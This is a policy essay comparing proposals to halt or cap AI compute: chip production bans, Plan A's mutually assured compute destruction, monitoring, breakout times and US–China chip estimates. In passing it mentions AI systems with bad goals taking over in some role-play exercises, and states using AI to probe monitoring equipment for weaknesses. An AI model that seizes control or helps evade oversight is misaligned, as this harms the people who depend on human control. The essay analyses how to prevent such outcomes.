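Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026, responds to the AI Futures Project's plan, which would hold back software while computing power kept growing. The essay leans toward a simpler restriction, a ban on new computing capacity and new chip factories while AI improves slowly through better software. If the agreement then collapsed, there would be less spare hardware for a sudden race.

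Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. With more computing power, developers can run very large models that reason in readable text, which are probably easier to control than smaller models whose reasoning nobody can read. Better software is also likely to leak to secret projects. Forethought suggests tightening security and favoring methods that need a great many chips or run badly on the hardware a secret project would have.

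The essay mainly argues that a government can correct a shortage of hardware more easily than an excess. It can build more data centers, but owners will fight the demolition of existing ones. That seems right about hardware, but better software is even harder to take back, because nobody can unlearn an algorithm. If the compute needed to train a forbidden model fell threefold a year, a hidden stock of 10,000 chips that would take eight years to train one today would take less than 11 months if training started two years from now.

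David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants to eliminate the hardware entirely, and in April 2026 set out a plan to dismantle the supply chain. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that removing advanced AI chips and the factories that make them is a simple way to stop the race to superintelligence, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. In an August interview with Democracy Now!, Krueger proposed stopping the construction of chips and data centers and taking some existing chips and factories offline.

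Under Krueger's plan, governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also watch former chip engineers for signs that anyone was making chips again. Krueger expects the alternatives to be worse. If dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, governments may end up spying on everyone with a computer, or bombing data centers in a panic after a disaster.

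Closing factories is at least easy to verify. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm that a plant has shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete halt to chip production as the fallback if inspectors cannot track new chips, and consider it feasible because there are so few plants. Most of these plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and could hardly accept as an ordinary treaty partner. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

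### How fast the chips would wear out

Once production stops, the stock of chips shrinks only as fast as they fail. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives a lifetime of one to three years. The estimate comes from a person described as a senior AI architect at Google's parent company, whose name Tom's Hardware could not verify. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the claim to what looks like a paid interview, in which experts have a reason to sound more certain than they are.

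The evidence Goedecke collected points to much longer lives. Google has said some of its AI chips were still running at full load after eight years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. In the best-cooled part of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, over 95% of the processors survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest.

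Newer chips use more power and may fail more often. TrendForce reports figures from Meta showing that 148 processor faults and 72 memory faults interrupted the training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s over 54 days. If every fault had meant a lost chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of these chips in that time, or about 9% a year. The permanent loss was probably lower, since a chip that stops a training run may work again after a restart or repair.

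Financial estimates of chip lifetimes are a poor guide to how long chips would stay in use if production stopped. According to SpaceDaily, cloud companies used to assume about six years, while Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* quotes critics who think two or three is realistic. The critics' estimates partly reflect how soon newer chips make old ones uncompetitive. Epoch AI found that recent chip designs dropped out of frontier training a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Without newer chips to switch to, owners would run the old ones until they broke.

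The table shows what happens to the two states in the earlier example if 9% of their chips fail each year, nobody replaces them and algorithms stay the same.

| Years after the halt | Chips left, larger state | Its time to 10^27 FLOP | Chips left, smaller state | Its time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 29 days | 111,000 | 260 days |
| 2 | 828,000 | 35 days | 92,000 | 315 days |
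| 5 | 624,000 | 46 days | 69,000 | 418 days |
| 10 | 389,000 | 74 days | 43,000 | 669 days |

These times exclude failures during the run itself. Failures alone shrink a stockpile slowly. The larger state's stockpile would take 27 years to fall to 79,000 chips, the number that gives a breakout time of one year. If only 2% of its chips failed each year, it would take about 125 years. A government that wants a one-year breakout time within a decade has to remove chips as well as stop making them.

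Still, even a modest increase would help the smaller state, which needed 44 days to detect a breakout and decide what to do. After about four and a half years without new chips, it would decide before the run ended. After ten years, it would have 30 days left to act.

If algorithms improve threefold each year, about one month of progress makes up for a year of chip failures. Breakout times would still fall by almost two thirds a year if chip production stopped, compared with seven eighths if the stock also grew by 180%. Stopping production therefore slows the fall in breakout times but cannot reverse it without strict limits on research. MIRI's draft includes such limits, while Forethought's alternative would let software advance.

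### A freeze favors the state that is ahead

The usual complaint about a halt is that it preserves the nine-to-one ratio. A worse problem for the smaller state is that the gap in days between the two breakout times grows, because both lengthen by the same percentage. With a detection lag of 14 days, the larger state could gain a head start of 245 days by breaking out at signing, or 609 days by breaking out ten years later.

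The smaller state also loses its factories, which matter more to it than to its rival. It could limit the larger state's head start to 117 days by installing 50,000 chips a month. Closing the factories on both sides more than doubles that head start immediately. That would confirm Chinese suspicions about American calls to slow down.

An equal ceiling on chips would solve this. If each state kept 79,000 chips and neither could make more, both would need a year, and whichever broke out first would gain only the 14 days before its rival noticed. The larger state would have to give up 92% of its chips and the smaller one 29%. Alternatively, the larger state could stop production immediately while the smaller one continued until their stocks were equal. MIRI's clause on yearly output allows unequal limits like these if both governments vote for them.

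Washington seems unlikely to give up 92% of its chips for the sake of fairness. It might if it believed, as MIRI and Krueger do, that whoever trained the forbidden model would probably lose control of it. Their proposals make much less sense to a government that worries mainly about China.

### What a halt would cost

Buying all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count at $30,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, would cost about $600 billion. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts the cost of a modern chip plant at $10 billion to $20 billion, so the fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips might add up to $400 billion. Newer chips and plants often cost more. These figures also leave out lost profits, the fall in share prices and the data centers, where Goedecke estimates that 30% to 50% of spending goes on land, power, cooling and similar items.

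Stopping production without buying anything out would cost less at first, because existing chips would keep serving customers and better software could get more work out of them for a time. The cost would rise as demand grew and the stock of chips didn't. MIRI cites the value of future AI services as a reason to let monitored production continue.

Supporters of a halt argue that it would do little damage outside AI. MIRI points out that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have specialized circuits and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. A plant could therefore stop making AI chips and continue making phone chips. But it would keep its machines and staff, and could go back to making AI chips after a breakout. To remove that option, governments would have to close plants that also make chips for phones and laptops.

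Krueger accepts this and thinks consumers would hardly notice going back ten years in chip technology, since phones and laptops have improved little in that time. Even if that is true of phones, people would notice losing the AI services they use every day. The less disruptive version of the proposal leaves much of the capacity in place, and governments would have to be far more frightened of AI than they are now to remove it.

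### Hidden chips matter more when legal ones are gone

Advocates of letting computing power grow object that a secret stock becomes more valuable as legal stocks shrink. A state that hid 100,000 chips, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible, would need about 289 days for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. A rival with a million chips that takes 30 days to decide can still finish first if it discovers the run by day 230. A rival limited to 79,000 chips would finish 76 days late even if it started its own run the same day, and one that had dismantled its whole chip industry could not respond with a training run.

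A hidden stock that would matter little while chips are plentiful could therefore be a decisive advantage once other chips are gone. Each government would have to trust that the other had handed over all its chips. A suspicious government would be tempted to hide some as insurance, which would justify the other's suspicion.

Chip failures could also provide cover for cheating. If 9% of chips fail each year, a state with a million chips would report 90,000 broken ones in the first year, and could secretly keep working chips by including them in that count. MIRI's draft closes this gap by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

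Hidden chips wear out too, and without production they can't be replaced. If 9% failed each year, 10,000 hidden chips would need almost 15 years for a run of 10^27 FLOP instead of eight. A stock of fewer than about 7,500 would never finish, because too many would fail before the work was done. Wear limits small stocks but barely affects large ones, since 100,000 chips would need only 12 more days. It doesn't limit chips that stay switched off in a warehouse until the state needs them. If 10^26 FLOP were enough, the minimum stock needed to finish would fall to about 750 chips.

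Supporters of a cap can reply that a rival doesn't have to win a training race if it can find the hidden site and shut it down. MIRI's draft allows members to respond to a violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. A rival needs few or no chips to shut down a site, but it has to know where the site is, which is harder than learning that it exists.

### Who could rebuild first

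People would still know how to run a chip factory after it closed, and how much this matters depends on how fast they could restart production. In February 2021, a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas. The plant needed more than a month to get back to nearly normal output, even though its staff and suppliers were still in place. A plant that had stood empty for years would take much longer, since the owner would have to rehire workers and test every machine. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the entire supply chain.

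The table compares breakout times when an agreement removes chips, factories or both. It assumes that the larger state can make 450,000 chips a month and the smaller one 50,000, and that idle factories take six months to deliver their first chips.

| What the agreement removes | Larger state | Smaller state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24–25 days | 4.3 months |
| Factories only | 29 days | 8.6 months |
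| Chips only, with factories idle | 8.1 months | 12.2 months |
| Chips and the whole supply chain | Perhaps a decade or more | Perhaps a decade or more |

While states keep their chips, demolishing a factory adds no more to breakout time than a long closure does, because if restarting takes longer than nine months, even the smaller state finishes its training run before any new chips arrive. Removing the chips has a much larger effect, lengthening the larger state's breakout time from under a month to about eight months and cutting the gap between the two states from roughly 230 days to 125. Dismantling the factories becomes worthwhile only after the chips have been removed.

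The objection about know-how is strongest at that point. If one state could rebuild the industry in five years and the other needed eight, the faster one would gain a three-year head start, several times the lead it could get today from having more chips. The advantage would go to whichever state had kept more engineers, tools and working factories for ordinary chips. Both states would therefore have a reason to preserve these for stated civilian purposes, and an inspector would find it hard to object to a factory that made chips for cars.

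Krueger answers that much of the knowledge would not survive. No single TSMC employee knows how to make the most advanced chips, because the knowledge is spread across the company. Krueger thinks this is why Chinese efforts to steal TSMC's methods have failed. Breaking up the teams would therefore destroy some knowledge that no document contains. MIRI's draft would also restrict research on making AI chips, though engineers could continue to improve ordinary ones.

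Rebuilding would also be hard to hide, since no state could build a frontier chip plant in secret today. Other governments would have years to notice the construction and respond. The slower state could not catch up by starting its own factories, so it would have to stop its rival's with sanctions or by force. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret construction to become possible as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, but by then hidden data centers would be the bigger problem.

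## The view that capacity can grow if each side can destroy the other's

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, called Plan A, in which the world's stock of AI computing power grows about ten-thousandfold in ten years and each state's data centers stand where a rival can destroy them. The group, which published the scenario in July 2026, expects the plan to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It recommends the plan but gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan, but he knows of no better one.

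### What the deal would restrict

The plan is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to limit software progress. Companies may still research new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium of governments decides which are too dangerous to use. Most improvement then comes from adding chips. The two governments raise a shared limit on capabilities together and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as good as the best human experts. They then have these systems work on alignment for several years before going further.

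The two governments don't trust each other, so they begin by finding the chips and having owners move them to sites that the other government can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives the authors' estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips.

That leaves 1.5% for a secret project. If China had 8% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, 1.5% of its stock would be about 24,000 chips, which would take more than three years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The authors calculate that a secret project of this size would need over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which would take much more computing than one such run. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach one in two years should expect the largest open data centers to do it in a few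 months, and should be even more alarmed by those.

This reply is fair about today's risks but much less reassuring about the later years of a deal, when better algorithms would let the same hidden chips do much more. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worries that researchers will find and publish an algorithm that makes modest hardware dangerous. Another replies that Plan A tries to slow progress in algorithms. But the plan also requires companies to publish what they find, so a secret project would learn of a breakthrough as soon as everyone else.

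### Why the authors prefer more chips to better software

Kokotajlo's main reason is that nobody can unlearn an algorithm, but governments can destroy data centers and return to something like the situation before the deal.

Spare computing could also be used for safety. Suppose developers find a method that makes AI systems trustworthy but takes ten times as much computing. In the scenario, the world's stock grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, so 17 months of growth would supply the extra computing. With a fixed stock, they could do only a tenth as much work. Kokotajlo thinks that keeping AI reasoning in readable text might require a similar increase. The argument is weaker from 2034, when growth in the scenario slows to between 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. At 0.2, a tenfold increase takes five years.

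Kokotajlo also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger numbers of a familiar kind. Developers can keep using the safety methods they have tested when they add data centers, but those methods may become useless if AI systems invent their own successors.

The extra computing helps only if researchers use it well. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might convince world leaders to shut down AI development.

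### Kill switches and data centers abroad

All this new capacity would make a breakout much faster, so the proposal includes mutually assured compute destruction, which lets each state destroy or disable the other's new data centers if the deal collapses. The proposal would use two methods to do this.

The first is a lock like the one Scher and Thiergart describe, but controlled by the rival instead of an international authority. American chips need a regular coded message from China to keep running, and Chinese chips need one from the United States. Politicians may not want to rely on such a lock for their country's safety.

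In the second method, the United States builds its new data centers in a country within easy reach of China, such as Mongolia, and China builds its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal breaks down, each can seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy their own chips first to stop the other side from taking them, which would eliminate the capacity just as effectively. If the data centers were in Northern Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at targets near Washington, D.C., which could easily start a world war.

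Host countries would gain jobs and perhaps a share in the data centers. They would also gain power over both superpowers, since they could themselves seize or destroy the sites. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over who gets that ability, though some governments would probably compete for it. But the survey of responses quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centers if Canada was chosen because it is an easy target for the United States.

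### How growth could make a collapse worse

Forethought supports a slowdown and is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but thinks that if such a deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if nobody had signed it. Its argument depends on two figures from the AI Futures Project. One is the growth of computing power, about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.1 to 0.3 later. The other is an estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

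From 2030 to the start of 2033, computing power grows by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 powers of ten, or roughly 100-fold. One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add 1.9 powers of ten, roughly another 100-fold, by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes the explosion 5 times as fast, so it is 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast at the start of 2033 and 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast by 2040.

| Year in which the deal collapses | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
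|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

These figures extend a model's assumptions far beyond anything observed. The explosion in 2040 would take a day and a half with the slowest growth after 2034 in the project's range, and about five hours with the fastest. Its duration depends more on how much research speeds up with each tenfold increase in computing power. If research speed rose with the square root of computing power, which is close to Parrack's estimate for today's labs, the explosion would take five weeks in 2033 and almost four days in 2040.

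A commenter on Forethought's post doubts that a year of progress could ever fit into a day, because more chips can't speed up some steps, such as waiting a week for an experiment's result. If ten weeks of the original year consisted of such waiting, a 625-fold speed-up would shrink the other 42 weeks to about 11 hours, but the explosion would still last more than ten weeks. AI systems might find ways to avoid some of the waiting, though probably not all of it on the first day. Such delays seem the best reason to doubt the 14-hour figure, and even a few weeks of unavoidable waiting would give other governments much more time to act.

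Banned algorithms would build up along with chips. Companies would have published algorithms that the consortium had banned, and a state that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough computing power for a fast intelligence explosion of their own, and the fear that another might start first would give each a reason to start.

Forethought admits that this matters less to people who are already very pessimistic. If an ordinary race has a 99% chance of ending in human extinction, making it faster can hardly make it worse. But if the risk of extinction is only 10% and a shortage of chips would normally prevent an explosion, the deal would supply the missing chips. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race, so he can see a 15% risk of catastrophe as a great improvement. For someone who puts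 the risk of a race at 10%, it would be worse, though that person would presumably also put the risk of Plan A below 15%.

### Acting before the explosion is over

By the project's figures, a state in 2033 would have about two weeks to detect a breakout, decide what to do and destroy the data centers. In 2040, it would have less than a day. A government that took 30 days to decide, as in the earlier examples, would be too late even in 2033.

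Detection would rely on public logs as well as inspectors. Under the proposal, research data centers would publish their activity as it happens, including their training methods, while keeping customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo distrusts auditors who visit once a month, because a company could do a lot between visits or fool the few people who came. Rival companies and foreign governments could study the logs immediately, and many of them would have a reason to report anything suspicious.

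Public logs help only if they are complete. Forethought thinks completeness would be very hard to guarantee against a government that wants to cheat, particularly one that can set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. It suggests that developers everywhere train their AI systems to refuse such work. But researchers who want to strengthen the equipment also need to look for its weaknesses, and a government planning to cheat is the most likely to remove the refusal training from its systems.

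Even when the data is accurate, people may disagree about what it means. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, while warnings about AI would come from experts who often disagree about whether a line of research is dangerous. In the scenario the essay criticizes, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that it may be able to build AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American regulators want to ban it, even though everyone can see the same research.

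Destroying a rival's data centers also takes time. A state that planned to cheat could first disable the locks on its chips, then fly in troops to defend its data centers while disrupting its rival's forces. Forethought suggests banning each state's military from the area around its own sites and from neighboring countries. The ban would slow a defense, but a determined state might need to hold out for only a few hours.

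It might also save its progress before the data centers were destroyed. If it kept copying out its model weights and new algorithms, it could start the next race well ahead. Alexander describes sites with network connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and with guards who search people for storage devices. These precautions could work well for weights, which are very large files, but they would do less to stop an engineer from remembering how a new algorithm works.

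The arrangement is also simpler with only two superpowers. Other countries would have 45% of active computing power in 2040, more than the United States. If Europe reached the frontier, Forethought expects that some of its data centers would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then depend on China to destroy part of Europe's computing power, and could do little if China and Europe broke the deal together.

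### What each side would have left

Forethought is most worried that a state could destroy its rival's data centers in time but wouldn't want to. Nuclear deterrence works because a government that fires first expects to be hit in return. In Plan A, the government that has to strike is the victim of the cheating, and it knows its own data centers will probably be destroyed in return. Fear of retaliation could therefore prevent the punishment the deal depends on.

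The chips that would survive make the problem worse for China. Under the plan, each country stores some chips out of its rivals' reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal.

| | United States | China | Others | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active computing power in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1 to 1.75 |
| Stored computing power | 80% | 8% | 12% | 1 to 10 |

While the active sites are running, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, a ratio Forethought rounds to 1 to 2. If both sides destroy them, only the stored chips remain, and China falls back to a tenth of the US total. Other countries' combined computing power would fall from more than the United States has to about a seventh as much.

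Suppose that each country has stored as much computing power as it owned when it signed, and that the United States would have needed a year for an intelligence explosion at that time. Under the project's fivefold rule, with their active chips in 2040, the United States would need about 25 hours and China 37. With only stored chips and the same algorithms, the United States would need a year and China five years. China's lag would therefore grow from 12 hours to four years.

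If the United States broke the deal, China could respond by racing or by destroying the American sites. Racing would let China keep its data centers, but it would finish at least 12 hours behind, plus the time it took to notice the breach. Destroying the American sites in time would stop the United States from finishing the next day, but would leave China much further behind. The choice depends on how much harm a lead of half a day could do. If the first state to finish wins for good, China loses the race either way, and destruction at least gives it several months to negotiate or find another way to stop the United States. If a short lead is harmless, China would lose far less by racing.

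The United States is in a stronger position than China in both cases. If it noticed a Chinese breakout within 12 hours, it could still finish first by racing. If it instead destroyed the Chinese sites and lost its own, it would regain its tenfold advantage. The threat to destroy the other side's sites is therefore more believable when the United States makes it, and it deters China more than it protects China.

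That advantage could also tempt the United States to end the deal. The LessWrong essay describes the opposite possibility, that China destroys everyone's data centers because its economy depends on them less than the American economy does. Either state would suffer enormous harm, but each would have to consider whether a future leader of the other might accept that harm. Storing chips in the same proportions as the active ones would remove the American temptation, because the destruction would leave the ratio unchanged. But the United States would then have to give up most of its fallback, presumably one of its main reasons to accept the plan.

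If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's capacity, the United States would have reason to regret the deal. China would race with over half as much computing power as the United States instead of a tenth, and would have access to every published American algorithm. Forethought thinks China could well end up dominant, given its industrial strength, and considers that a dire outcome. Kokotajlo answers that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout the scenario. That is true on the plan's figures, but the lead shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold.

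### Factories and robots would have to go too

Destroying the data centers would achieve little if the factories survived. In the earlier examples, factories mattered most after a state had lost its chips, and they would matter far more at 2040 production levels. If computing power grows by 0.2 powers of ten (about 58%) in the final year, factories add about 3,700 times the world's pre-deal stock that year, or about ten times that stock every day. A state that kept its factories could recover its pre-deal capacity within hours of finding somewhere to run the new chips.

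Each government would therefore have to destroy the other's chip factories and the robots that could quickly build new ones. The plan puts these in special economic zones within a rival's reach. In the scenario, AI and robots do most of the work by this point, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs in 2036–37. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. It expects the pressure against this to be orders of magnitude greater than Nvidia's successful lobbying of the US government to lift export controls on its chips.

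The threat therefore becomes less believable as acting on it becomes more urgent. Early in the deal, destroying computing capacity would damage each economy less, and governments would have weeks to act. By 2040, it would ruin both economies, and governments would have only hours. Forethought raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without waiting for human approval. That would remove hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy both economies before anyone had checked it.

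### Kokotajlo's replies and the disputes in between

Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be huge and thinks it should be, because governments would otherwise threaten destruction over tariffs. With damage that severe, they would use it only to stop something even worse, such as a rival about to gain the power to conquer them. They would settle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

The interview also covers the case that worries Forethought. A new American president who favors AI takes office after several years of progress on alignment. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely, and other governments are doubtful but not frightened enough to wreck their own economies. The United States goes ahead, betting that they won't carry out their threats. Kokotajlo admits that this could end badly if the companies are wrong, but considers it much better than today's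 race, because researchers would have had years to study the problem and other governments would have seen the evidence.

This answer is reasonable if governments judge the danger about right. But Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and such a mistake would take effect at 25 or 625 times the speed. Kokotajlo accepts that Forethought's concerns are real and would be very happy with its alternative, a ban on new data centers while algorithms improve.

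The AI Futures Project has also tested the plan in about ten role-playing exercises, which began with the American and Chinese players willing to make a deal. These went much better on average than about 90 others that mostly began without one. But in roughly two of the ten, a new administration lifted the restrictions, development sped up, and AI systems with bad goals took over. In at least one of those games, the players had limited computing for AI development without making research public, so several years of delay had produced little progress on alignment. Ten games among people interested in AI can't show how often real governments would act this way, but the failures resemble the one Forethought predicts.

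Other critics doubt that governments would sign at all. The LessWrong essay criticizes Plan A for having no rules for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about AI that learns on the job, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The essay asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the scenario's authors replied that they had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal, but that muddling through with open research would still be better than the present situation.

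Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* questions the assumption that China's leaders will want the deal once they understand what superintelligence could do. They might understand and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposes their research and limits their military. Plan A would require them not only to open their laboratories but also to build a large part of their economy where the United States could destroy it.

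### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a simpler kind of deterrence in 2025, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, attack the data center. The three argued that sabotage is easy enough that the major AI powers are already in this position. *5 Plan A scenarios* presents a version of the idea as an alternative to Plan A. In this version, states simply agree that each may take strong action when another seems to be moving toward superintelligence.

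No state would have to move its data centers abroad or let a rival switch off its chips. The threat would also be easier to carry out, since hackers can damage a rival's training run without their own country automatically losing its data centers. But if sabotage is easy, governments might use it over much smaller disputes, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid. Governments would also have to rely on spies to learn what a rival was training, and a physical attack would hit the rival's home territory.

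Unlike a matching breakout, sabotage doesn't require any chips, which is a clear advantage for a state that has few. In the earlier example, the weaker state would have 15 days after detection to sabotage the stronger state's run, which might be enough if its leaders had decided in advance what to do.

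## How unequal American and Chinese capacity is

The examples so far gave one state nine times as many chips as the other, which is Parrack's estimate for October 2026. Latent compute also includes stored parts, factories and data centers, and the American advantage varies widely among them. Published estimates of the American advantage in chips already in place range from about six to one to nine to one. Nvidia's chip output for 2026 is about 26 times that of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

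### Installed chips

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a May 2025 commentary, put the United States at 77% of AI computing capacity and China at 12%. That is a ratio of 6.4 to one, although the commentary also describes the American advantage as roughly tenfold. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and Chinese production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2 to one.

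A rough calculation shows how the ratio could have reached nine to one since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, presumably for the end of 2025. An American share of 72% would be 12.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million. The ratio was therefore about six to one.

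According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei and Nvidia, Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei will produce 880,000. Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese output, so China as a whole will make about 1.1 million. If the United States gets 72% of Nvidia's chips, it will end the year with about 29 million H100-equivalents and China with 3.1 million, a ratio of 9.3 to one.

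This sum leaves out the chips Google and Amazon added in 2026, which would raise the ratio, and any that China imported or smuggled that year, which would lower it. The ratio could easily be off by two or three points. The sum still suggests that nine to one is about right for the end of 2026, and that older shares understate the gap because Chinese production has not kept up.

### Why the counts differ

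Some counts sort AI chips by owner and others by location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to its owner, even if the chip is abroad or rented to a customer. It reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is close to the 72% located in the United States, but the two figures don't cover all the same chips, because these companies also run data centers abroad and other firms own chips in the United States. Location is the better guide to breakout capacity, because a government can take over a data center on its own territory. If the United States tried to use an American company's data center abroad, the host country could cut the power.

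Smuggling could change the Chinese total considerably. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. China's total stock at that date would be 1.6 million at the low end of this range and 2.9 million at the high end, giving the United States an advantage of about eight to one or four to one, respectively. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

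A newer figure points to the upper half of the range. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. That would be enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. If many of the chips were newer models, which do more work per watt, they would be equivalent to more H100s.

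**Chip quality** makes the Chinese stock less useful than its peak speed suggests. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, has about four fifths of the peak speed of an H100. But McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that it performs only 60% as well. If that is right, peak speed overstates the 910C's relative performance by about a third.

The difference may be larger for training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also says Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Huawei's software has presumably improved since then, but a government in a hurry would prefer Nvidia chips.

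**Rented chips** are the least known part of Chinese capacity. Chinese companies have been able to rent American chips in foreign data centers, but cloud providers do not publish how much these companies rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that treats such remote access as an export and requires a license. Existing customers have until February 17, 2027 to get one or lose access, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

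In the same report, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, which gives a clue to the amount. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and the contracts were for three years, that money would have rented about 240,000 of them. Both the price and the contract length are guesses, and this business is probably only part of the total. The total hardly matters for a breakout, however, because Washington could cut off rented chips on the first day.

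Nobody outside China has a complete list of its data centers. The Federal Reserve (2026) calls the available figures for Chinese clusters lower-bound estimates, and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because too little is known. An American estimate of China's breakout time would therefore be less certain than a Chinese estimate of America's.

### Huawei's stored dies and memory

Huawei built up two large stocks of foreign parts before American controls stopped it. The first was of dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. TSMC made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, believing they were for another customer. RAND estimated that they could provide as much computing power as a million H100s, far more than the highest estimates of smuggled chips at the time.

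The second was of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in the last months of 2024, just before controls took effect. RAND thought in May 2025 that this would last them a few years.

Epoch AI has since estimated how quickly Huawei used the memory. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 of its 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of its 910C chips, with eight each. That takes 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million if one chip in five fails during packaging. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory met some of Huawei's needs in 2025, which leaves enough stock for 430,000 instead. In the model, Huawei uses all of the remaining stock in 2026.

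The same method works for the dies. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so the chips made by the end of 2025 contain 1.5 million dies, or 1.9 million counting those lost to packaging failures. Making another 430,000 910Cs in 2026 would take about 1.1 million more. That would bring the total to three million, leaving almost no dies to spare.

If no chips had failed in packaging, about 600,000 dies would remain, equivalent to perhaps 200,000 H100s by RAND's conversion. That number could be higher if SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made some of the dies in the 910s, or lower if many of TSMC's dies were faulty. But leftover dies would add little to a quick breakout unless Huawei had also saved or smuggled enough HBM. The 20% of the HBM stacks that went to other Chinese companies could supply about 260,000 chips like the 910C, though those companies have probably used most of those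 stacks too.

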